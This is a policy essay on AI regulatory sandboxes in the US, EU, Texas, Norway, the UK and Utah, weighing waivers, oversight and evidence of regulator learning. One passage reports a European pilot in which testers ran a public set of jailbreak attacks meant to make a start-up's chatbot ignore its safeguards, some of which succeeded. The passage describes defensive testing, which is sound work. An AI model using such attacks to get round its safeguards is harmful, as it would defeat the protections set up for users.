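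A better argument for an outside decision-maker is that officials have more to fear from approving a bad product than from refusing a good one. If an agency waives a rule and someone dies, the public will blame the agency. If it refuses, the people the product would have helped may never know what they missed. A product may also fall under several agencies, and a central office could save its maker from negotiating with each separately.

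OSTP may have the opposite bias. The bill's four purposes for the programme concern AI development, economic opportunity, jobs and innovation. None mentions safety or learning how to regulate. An agency that refused a waiver because of a danger to patients could therefore lose its case before an office whose job is to promote the technology.

Business groups have already suggested rules to relax. Lawfare reports that the US Chamber of Commerce objects to requiring lenders to explain credit refusals, because some AI models are hard to interpret. Business Roundtable, a group of chief executives, wants the Federal Reserve to exempt generative AI from 2011 guidance on how banks manage the risks of their models. A waiver could lift the guidance entirely. It could lift the credit regulation too, but a statute also requires lenders to give reasons, and the bill would not let OSTP waive that statute.

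### The critics and Nabil's repairs

WGA (2025), a union of film and television writers, objects that ten years is far longer than any pilot needs, and that the bill could arguably apply to any law or regulation that covers an AI company. The first objection is strong, especially because the director would have to grant most renewals. The second is overstated because the bill covers rules and guidance, not statutes. But many statutes leave the details to an agency, so a company excused from that agency's rules might have few specific duties left.

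Goodwin complains in *The Rise of OIRA 2.0* that the White House could exempt individual businesses with little transparency. He is policy director of the Center for Progressive Reform, which joined dozens of other groups in opposing the bill. OSTP would have to publish its criteria for judging risk, after public comment, and give Congress the application materials once a year. But the public would have no right to comment on an individual application and might learn of a waiver only from the company's website. His complaint is therefore largely justified for the period before a waiver is granted, when an objection would be most useful.

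Some supporters of sandboxes also dislike this one. Nabil (2025), in *Why the United States Needs Better-Designed AI Sandboxes*, a paper for the National Taxpayers Union Foundation, proposes five changes, including making learning how to regulate the programme's main purpose and replacing the central sandbox with several run by the agencies that know each field. The Food and Drug Administration, for instance, could run one for medical devices. OSTP lacks these agencies' enforcement powers and expertise, and he thinks letting it override them would sideline them.

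He also proposes limiting waivers to rules that obstruct a test, publishing clear criteria for choosing companies, and requiring regular reviews that turn test results into rules for everyone. He considers the bill's annual message to Congress too slow and too political for this last purpose.

Nabil's second repair would protect the public most, because an agency with the final decision could refuse a waiver it thought dangerous. The repair would also bring back excessive caution, but Congress could reduce this by keeping the bill's deadline and its requirement of written reasons, and by letting a company challenge a refusal in court.

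Some critics object even when specialist regulators hold the power to waive rules. A Senate draft of the CLARITY Act, a bill on cryptoassets, would require six financial regulators to set up or identify their own "AI innovation labs", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Senate Republicans Release Updated Crypto Market Structure Text* (2026). In Americans for Financial Reform's *Coalition Opposes AI Sandbox in Crypto Bill* (2026), 78 organisations objected that these labs would let financial firms use AI without supervision or enforcement. They were more concerned about what protection would remain than about which office waived the rules.

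The SANDBOX Act is not law. PolicySoup's *SANDBOX Act*, a page on a bill-tracking site, listed it as still in committee in June 2026, and there appears to have been no vote since. In September, the Center for American Progress' *The SANDBOX Act Uses AI Policy as a Trojan Horse* was still attacking it as an unprecedented tool for broad deregulation. The bill will lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

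### Guidance without a waiver in the EU

Sandboxes under the EU's AI Act help companies comply with the rules but don't waive them. The European Union's *Art. 57 AI Act AI regulatory sandboxes* describes how a company agrees on a plan with a national authority, then develops and tests its system under supervision before putting it on the market. The authority explains what the law requires and how to comply. A separate article gives one narrow form of relief by letting some public-interest projects reuse personal data collected for another purpose.

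The main benefit is protection from fines, which for most breaches of the Act can reach €15 million or 3 percent of a large company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A company is protected as long as it follows the plan and the authority's guidance in good faith. It is still liable for any damage, and the authority can suspend the test if the company cannot reduce a serious risk.

If a test also involves other laws, such as those on data protection, the regulator responsible for those laws gives up its power to fine only if it actively helped supervise the test and gave guidance on compliance. An AI authority therefore cannot waive a data protection regulator's fines, whereas OSTP could waive another agency's rule even if that agency objected.

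The EU design also leaves room for leniency, because authorities must use their discretion to support innovation and could interpret a vague requirement generously. When the test ends, the authority writes an exit report, which the company can use to show that its product complies. The bodies that check products must take the report "positively into account". A careless report from one authority could therefore speed the sale of a weak product throughout the EU.

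Outsiders may find such a mistake hard to detect. An authority can publish an exit report only if the company agrees, and even the European Commission needs the company's consent to read it. Authorities must produce annual reports that cover incidents and lessons, but they can choose to publish only an abstract.

As adopted in 2024, Article 58 of the Act limits participation in a test to a period that suits the project's complexity and scale. The authority can extend that period, and there is no single maximum for every test. Authorities have three months to answer an application, but the article does not make approval automatic if they miss the deadline.

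Each member state originally had to have a sandbox running by 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation amending the Act, moved this deadline to 2 August 2027. It also lets the Commission's AI Office run an EU-level sandbox with priority for smaller companies, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*.

The extra year gives national authorities time to prepare, but companies may still have little time to use the sandboxes. Most duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, now apply from 2 December 2027, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. A company that entered a sandbox on deadline day would have four months to finish its test before those duties began.

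### Texas and the agency's consent

The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, which contains the state's AI safe harbor, also created a sandbox. The Department of Information Resources, which manages technology for the state government, runs it in consultation with a state AI council. A company can test a system without the licence or registration it would normally need, but only if both the department and every responsible agency approve. Utah similarly requires an agency to sign any agreement that relaxes its rules.

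The applicant must describe the system's likely effects on consumers, privacy and public safety, and plan for anything that goes wrong. During the test, state agencies may not punish the applicant for breaking a waived rule. The applicant must report every three months on the system's performance and risks, and on what users think of it. That would produce about eight reports in two years, compared with three under the SANDBOX Act.

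An agency has less power once the test has begun. If it finds that the system poses an undue risk to the public, it can recommend that the department remove the company, but it cannot order the removal. The department can also extend a test beyond the 36-month limit for good cause.

Texas does not allow waivers of the bans in its AI law, but those bans mostly cover deliberate wrongdoing. If the state waived a medical licensing rule for a carelessly designed chatbot, patients would depend for protection mainly on the terms the licensing agency required before consenting.

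### How an order's conditions disappeared in six months

In January 2025, the US government planned to use access to federal land to obtain safety information about the most powerful AI models. President Joe Biden's order of 14 January, *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025), told the Defense and Energy departments to look for at least three sites each. Companies could lease the sites to build data centers capable of training models at or near the state of the art.

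The departments had to include certain terms in the leases, as far as their legal powers and the public interest allowed. One term concerned model weights, the numbers that determine how an AI model responds. Anyone who steals them can run the model without its developer's safeguards. Another concerned cooperation with the AI Safety Institute, a part of NIST that tested advanced models.

On 23 July 2025, President Donald Trump revoked the whole order. The new order, published in the Federal Register as *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025), also offers federal land for data centers, but without those terms.

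| Subject | Lease terms under the January order | July order |
|---|---|---|
| Security | Follow federal standards for cyber, physical and supply-chain security, including protection of model weights | No required terms for companies, though military leases remain subject to security considerations |
| Testing of models | Sign an agreement with the AI Safety Institute on joint research and evaluations of serious risks | No requirement |
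| National security | Work with the government on regular assessments of models developed on the site | No requirement |
| Investors | Report who is funding the work, and limit the role of anyone the departments consider a security risk | No requirement |
| Electricity | Obtain enough new clean power to match the data center's use hour by hour | No requirement |

The testing term was weaker than a licence, because the January order did not set a standard that a model had to pass or give the institute power to stop its release. But an outsider could have checked whether a company had signed the agreement, and the institute would have had a basis for studying models that no general federal law required companies to submit for testing. A company could have avoided these duties by building on private land.

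The July order gives companies faster environmental reviews and possible loans, grants and tax incentives. A project can qualify in several ways, including by adding more than 100 megawatts of electricity demand or committing at least $500 million. Departments may still be able to negotiate security or testing terms in individual leases, but the order does not direct them to.

The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Accelerates Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025) justified the revocation by citing "pages of DEI and climate requirements" in the earlier order. The clean-power term is a climate requirement, but the security and testing terms fit neither label, and Trump could have kept them while removing the rest.

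The January order lasted 190 days. The departments had until 30 June to work out how companies could apply for leases, and no company appears to have signed one under Biden's terms before the revocation. If one had, the security and testing duties in its lease would probably have stayed in force, because a signed contract does not normally end when the policy behind it changes.

Nabil describes a similar reversal in finance. The CFPB ended its sandbox and its programme of no-action letters in 2022 under Biden, then announced in early 2025 under Trump that it would accept applications again. He warns that a future administration could likewise end a federal AI sandbox that lacked bipartisan support.

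Conditions in a regulation or statute are harder to undo. California's DMV, for example, would normally need another public process to repeal its latest rules for driverless vehicles. The EU needed the agreement of its Parliament and member states just to move the sandbox deadline by a year. If Congress had required model evaluations in every federal lease for an advanced AI data center, Trump would have needed a new law to remove them.

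## Do regulators learn from sandboxes and gain capacity?

Officials who run sandboxes say they learn a great deal, and some have turned what they learned into public guidance. There is much less evidence that sandboxes help governments catch companies that break the law. The best-known statistical research measures how much money participants raised, and most of the research on learning relies on officials' own accounts of their programmes.

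Learning is only part of a regulator's capacity. An official who spends six months with one company may come to understand its software very well, but the regulator also needs enough staff, legal powers, independence, and information about companies that never applied to the sandbox.

### Money raised in the UK sandbox

The most detailed figures come from the FCA's sandbox for financial firms. *Inside the Regulatory Sandbox* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2020) tracked the capital that British financial start-ups raised between early 2014 and mid-2019. The FCA had admitted 118 firms in five groups by then. The study excluded large companies such as Lloyds and HSBC, as well as firms with missing data, which left 56 start-ups.

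The FCA picks firms it considers innovative, and investors might have liked those firms even without the sandbox, so the study could not simply compare sandbox firms with all others. It first compared firms already in the sandbox with firms the FCA admitted later. It then matched 54 sandbox firms with 158 firms outside the sandbox by age, industry, location and the chief executive's gender.

Both comparisons gave nearly the same result. Firms raised about 15 percent more capital after entering the sandbox, or roughly $700,000 more for an average deal. The average chance of raising any money in a given quarter was 6.1 percent, and entry added 3.1 percentage points. If quarters are independent, a firm's chance of raising money within a year would rise from about 22 percent to about 32 percent. The effect peaked in the third quarter after entry and faded after about two years.

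The 15 percent figure is less reliable than the change in probability. Firms raised nothing in more than 90 percent of quarters, and because zero has no logarithm, the main calculation uses the logarithm of one plus the amount raised. With so many zeros, the estimated percentage depends partly on whether the data are in dollars or millions of dollars. Cornelli and colleagues also tried methods better suited to zeros and still found a benefit.

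Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan (2022), in *The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry*, studied the same five groups and found less benefit. They paired each sandbox firm with one similar outsider, which left 38 pairs for fundraising and 46 for company accounts. The sandbox firms did better than the outsiders, but no better after entering than before. This suggests that the FCA admitted firms that were already promising, although a study with so few pairs could easily miss a moderate benefit. They also found that after one firm entered, more start-ups appeared in its industry and raised more money. They suggest that newcomers could copy solutions the FCA had already accepted, so the industry may have learned from the sandbox too.

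Neither study shows whether customers were safer or whether the FCA became a better regulator. Cornelli and colleagues acknowledge that it was too early to assess the effects on consumers or financial stability. The published version, *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2024), also reports that sandbox firms survived longer and obtained more patents. But a lender can raise capital, patent its software and stay in business for years while misleading its customers.

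To study safety, researchers would need to compare complaints and losses per customer at sandbox firms with those at similar firms outside the sandbox. To study learning, they would need a record of what the FCA did differently afterwards, such as changing a rule or catching a type of fraud sooner. That record matters more because Cornelli and colleagues think investors treated admission to the sandbox as a sign of quality. If so, investors were relying on the FCA's judgement, the quality of which nobody has measured.

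### Three officials in Norway

Norway's data protection authority runs an AI sandbox that waives no rules. Its lawyers, technologists and social scientists spend three to six months helping a company or public body work out how privacy law applies to its system, then publish their conclusions. The authority completed 16 projects between 2021 and the end of 2024. Paul and Åm (2025) read the project documents and interviewed three of the officials for *From watchdogs to partners in tech innovation*.

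These officials mostly learned what vague legal terms such as "fairness" require of a real system. They also valued projects in unfamiliar fields, such as education, and projects with experienced organisations that had already worked through the legal problems.

In one project, the Norwegian University of Science and Technology gave 15 people Microsoft's Copilot assistant, with access to all the documents and emails each of them could open. The trial showed that Copilot would receive a student's health information if the student wrote to ask for special exam arrangements because of an illness. Copilot could also assess how people in a meeting felt. The university decided against full deployment. The authority found these problems while 15 people were using the system instead of thousands, as supporters of sandboxes hope.

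The officials also hoped that the projects would improve their inspections by teaching them which questions to ask, but they gave no example of this. One said that "when we're finished with a project, we're finished with the project." In one case, the authority had told the national welfare agency that it needed a clearer legal basis for software that predicts sick leave. The advice had apparently led to no change, and the officials thought they were fairly unlikely to return to take enforcement action.

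Evidence from Norway partly supports Allen's concern that sandboxes take staff away from ordinary supervision. One official said that running the sandbox meant the authority had to pass up enforcement it should have carried out. Each project takes about half of a manager's time, plus two other people. If those two spend as much time on it as the manager, four six-month projects a year use about three full-time staff, or 4 percent of the 68 people the authority had in 2023. The government also provided extra money for the sandbox, whose budget grew from 3 million kroner in 2020 to 9.2 million in 2022. The sandbox therefore probably does reduce enforcement, but only slightly.

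A subtler risk is that officials start to see the law as the company does. In the welfare agency's case, an official described legal barriers as holding back innovation and wanted to press the ministry to change the law. The authority's main job is to enforce data protection law. The official may have been right that the law needed changing, and a regulator that discovers an outdated rule should say so. But the people whose medical and employment records the software would use had no comparable part in the discussions.

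Three interviews are a small sample. All three people had worked on the sandbox and had reason to speak well of it, so their enthusiasm is weaker evidence than the problems they admitted.

### What six other countries count as learning

Brazil, Colombia, Mauritius, Mexico, Rwanda and Thailand have planned or opened AI sandboxes without first passing a comprehensive AI law. Their officials are still deciding which rules to write, so in that respect they have more to learn from a sandbox than Norway's officials do.

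| Country | What officials count as learning | Visible result |
|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Seeing how AI systems use data, and teaching companies what the law requires | None apparent |
| Colombia | Finding out whether companies can build privacy protection into AI from the start | National guidelines on AI and data protection in 2024 |
| Mauritius | "Learning by doing", by working directly with AI systems in use | Government guidance, including a circular on a chatbot for personnel rules |
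| Mexico | Sharing experience among officials, legislators and companies, with British help | A report on how a sandbox could work |
| Rwanda | Drawing lessons that make later AI rules easier to introduce | None apparent |
| Thailand | Collecting set types of information from companies, on test terms agreed with them | None apparent |

Most of these are aims from official documents, and some of the programmes may never get beyond the planning stage. None of the six appears to have published a final report on its results. Colombia has the most results, and its sandbox is a fairly clear case of a trial leading to guidance for everyone. The sandbox helped produce the country's first official guidelines on data protection and AI, which require better anonymisation and detailed records of how a system was designed.

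None of the six seems to have tried different rules and compared the results. Officials who watch one company under one set of terms can learn how its product works, but not whether different terms would have protected people better. In the elevator case, the state could have inspectors recheck every elevator in one city and one in ten in another. It would then learn how many dangerous faults the extra inspections caught and whether they were worth the cost. After the first phase of its prescription pilots, Utah could similarly vary how many renewals physicians review.

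### Experts and applicants in the EU

The EU is about to try AI regulatory sandboxes in 27 countries at once. In *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act*, Ahern (2025) doubts that every country has the capacity to run one, that the countries will coordinate well, or that companies will want to take part.

Spain's sandbox shows how much expertise a regulator may need. In June 2025 it was the only one running in any member state, and it had accepted 12 of 44 applicants. Their systems included software for credit ratings, facial recognition, screening job candidates, detecting cyberattacks on electricity distribution, and monitoring patients by telephone. Few authorities employ experts in all these fields. Spain has involved its data protection and medicines agencies, so no single office needs all the expertise, but the agencies then have to agree on their advice.

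Other countries were much further behind. Five were preparing a sandbox, four had announced that they intended to create one, and Ahern found no detailed public plans in 16. Her count omits Greece. She relied on public sources, so some of the 16 may have been preparing quietly. The EU has since given them all an extra year.

Ahern's survey offers slight evidence that experience with one sandbox helps with the next. By her list, eight of the ten countries that had an AI sandbox or plans for one had already run a financial sandbox, compared with at least half of the other 16. She thinks that experience may have sped up their planning. But governments with more skilled staff may have been quicker to set up both kinds.

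Ahern's main worry about coordination is that national authorities will interpret the AI Act differently. Companies could then choose the country with the easiest sandbox. An authority known for being strict might get few applicants and learn little, while a lenient one would see many companies but have less reason to ask them hard questions.

Ahern also explains why companies might stay out of sandboxes. An EU sandbox does not suspend any general rules and cannot certify that a product complies with the law. A company may have to show trade secrets to officials who also deal with its competitors, and the officials might discover serious problems with its product. Advisers told her that larger companies may prefer to rely on their own lawyers and the ordinary compliance process. If they do, regulators could learn a lot about the difficulties of start-ups but little about the systems that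 affect the most people.

Norway's experience suggests this fear is somewhat overstated. Its authority offered no exemptions and insisted on publishing its findings, yet it received 25 applications for four places in the first round and 21 for four in the second. But most of its projects involved the public sector, and a hospital or welfare agency has less to fear from competitors than a private company. The officials also doubted that regulators would learn as much from a sandbox that granted exemptions.

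### Technical tests in an exit report

Much of what regulators learn in a sandbox comes from documents and conversation, but a recent European pilot added test results. *The AI Assessment Sandbox Configurator* (Buscemi, Castignani and colleagues, 2026) describes software that collects the results of different tests in one format so that a regulator can compare them. The team tried part of it on a chatbot from an Italian start-up that helps organisations assess the privacy risks of their own projects.

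Testers at a Luxembourg research institute tried a public set of attacks on the start-up's chatbot, all designed to make an AI model ignore its safeguards. A "non-trivial proportion" succeeded. The start-up added protections, and the chatbot resisted better in a second round. Legal experts then judged the remaining risk, and the results became an appendix to the official exit report.

This is better evidence than a company's description of its own safeguards, because someone else can repeat the tests. But Buscemi and colleagues do not publish the attacks' success rates, so an outsider cannot tell whether they fell from, say, 40 percent to 5 percent or only to 35 percent. The start-up also knew what kind of attack to expect in the second round, so a test with new attacks would have been more convincing.

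The pilot covered only one chatbot, and the people reporting on it had built the software it tested. A project consortium acted as the regulator, so no national authority had to decide whether the chatbot was safe enough. The software's feature for detecting later changes to the results was not in use.

The pilot also shows how a regulator can gain evidence without gaining much capacity. The research institute had the technical skill. If an authority hired the institute for every test, it would get good data, but its own staff might still be unable to tell whether the institute had chosen the right tests. In the proposed system, the tester selects them in consultation with the company, and the company could steer the choice away from its weak points. The final report lists every test, but an official could notice a missing one only by knowing it should have been there. Even in this small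 pilot, technical, legal and subject experts interpreted the same results differently.

### Complaints in Utah's legal sandbox

Utah's Supreme Court opened a separate sandbox for legal services in 2020. Companies in it can offer legal help in ways the court's rules would otherwise forbid, such as through people who are not lawyers. Unlike most programmes, the sandbox has published the number of complaints relative to the number of services.

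The programme's *Sandbox Complaint Form* defines three kinds of harm to customers: getting a wrong or inappropriate legal result, failing to exercise a legal right because of ignorance or bad advice, and buying an unnecessary or inappropriate service. These definitions are more specific than the general duty of care in many agreements, and they let officials count the same kinds of harm at every company.

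The early figures were encouraging. IAALS, a legal reform institute at the University of Denver, reported in *Data from Utah’s Sandbox Shows Extraordinary Promise, Refutes Fears of Harm* that about 2,500 clients had sought more than 3,000 services, including over 550 that software delivered with a lawyer's involvement. Clients made about one complaint for every 1,000 services, and one complaint about harm for every 1,500. By September 2022, the rate was below one complaint for every 4,800 services, according to the Utah Office of Legal Services Innovation's *Office of Legal Services Innovation Update* (2022). The companies had also reached 15 of the 17 Utah counties with fewer than one lawyer per 1,000 residents.

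The office counted uses as well as problems, which the FAA failed to do with its night drone waivers. But the figures do not refute fears of harm, because the early rate rested on just two complaints about harm. The true rate could plausibly have been anywhere from about one in 400 to one in 12,000.

Complaints also miss most of the harm that customers don't recognise, since someone who loses a right through bad advice may never find out they had it. If only one harmed customer in 100 complained, a rate of one complaint per 4,800 services would mean harm in about one service in 48. Nobody knows the real proportion, and there is no comparable figure for ordinary Utah lawyers. The complaint rate may have fallen because the services improved, or because companies were handling a larger share of simple matters.

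An outside evaluation could help answer such questions. IAALS's *Utah Sandbox Evaluation* consists of four interim reports covering August 2020 to February 2025, which is more than most sandboxes have produced. However, the sandbox is largely based on a model that IAALS published in 2019, so the evaluators, who may well be careful and honest, are partly judging their own institute's idea.

The sandbox is in its second phase, which the court has authorised until August 2027, and the Utah State Bar houses its operations, according to the programme's page, *Utah Legal Services Innovation Office*. A feedback form from the Utah Office of Legal Services Innovation lists seven participating organisations. Moving to the bar gives the programme an established home, but the bar is the lawyers' professional body, and its members could lose business to the companies the programme supervises. Utah's medical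 board has the same conflict over prescription software.

By August 2027, the programme will have been a pilot for about seven years. Its low complaint rate has not yet persuaded the court to turn the pilot into a general rule. The court may have good reasons to wait, since so much harm never leads to a complaint.

### Four people and the agencies around them

Utah's AI office reportedly has a staff of four. They oversee five agreements covering prescriptions and physical therapy, as well as ElizaChat's chatbot for teenagers, and officials told the medical board that they had about 40 new proposals to evaluate. If each proposal took one person three weeks, evaluating all 40 would take almost two-thirds of the staff's working year, leaving just over a third for all other work, including reading reports from companies already in the programme.

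With a staff of four, the office cannot employ a specialist in every field of medicine, so it borrows expertise from the medical board, unpaid advisers, the companies' own physicians and outside evaluators. But it still needs staff who can question what the specialists and companies tell it. Someone had to notice, for example, that Doctronic's 97 percent agreement figure came from a process in which a second review could only raise the score. Volunteers also have other jobs, and take much of what they learned with them when they leave.

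The office depends most on the companies for basic facts, such as how often physicians agree with the software. Checking these figures independently would be expensive but feasible. If the companies handled 10,000 renewals a month and an outside clinician rechecked 5 percent of them at ten minutes each, the work would take about 83 hours a month, or roughly half a full-time job. The state could require the companies to pay for it, as long as the state chose the clinician.

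The numerical pass marks in the office's later agreements show that it has learned from its first pilots. Such changes are better evidence of learning than interviews because anyone can compare the earlier and later documents.

Most of that knowledge is in an office that doesn't enforce ordinary law. If a company began renewing prescriptions in Utah without an agreement, the Division of Professional Licensing would have to investigate it. The Division of Consumer Protection enforces the state's law on mental health chatbots. Both divisions would need staff who can read an AI system's decision logs and tell whether a company's tests were realistic.

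The licensing division has had some chance to learn, since it helps monitor Doctronic and set the benchmarks. The clearest sign of new capacity would be the division using what it learned from Doctronic to catch a company that never applied.

In Norway, one authority both runs the sandbox and enforces the law, which should make such cases easier to find, but its officials could not give an example after almost four years. In Utah, one office also has to pass what it learns to another. The FAA had trouble learning from its drone programmes even within a single agency, partly because it kept the flight data in different places.

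The gap will matter more if Utah turns its pilots into a general law. Five companies that each report monthly, as Legion does, produce 60 reports a year. If the legislature let any qualified company prescribe this way and 50 did, they would produce 600. Those reports would probably go to the licensing division instead of the office that had spent years learning to read them.
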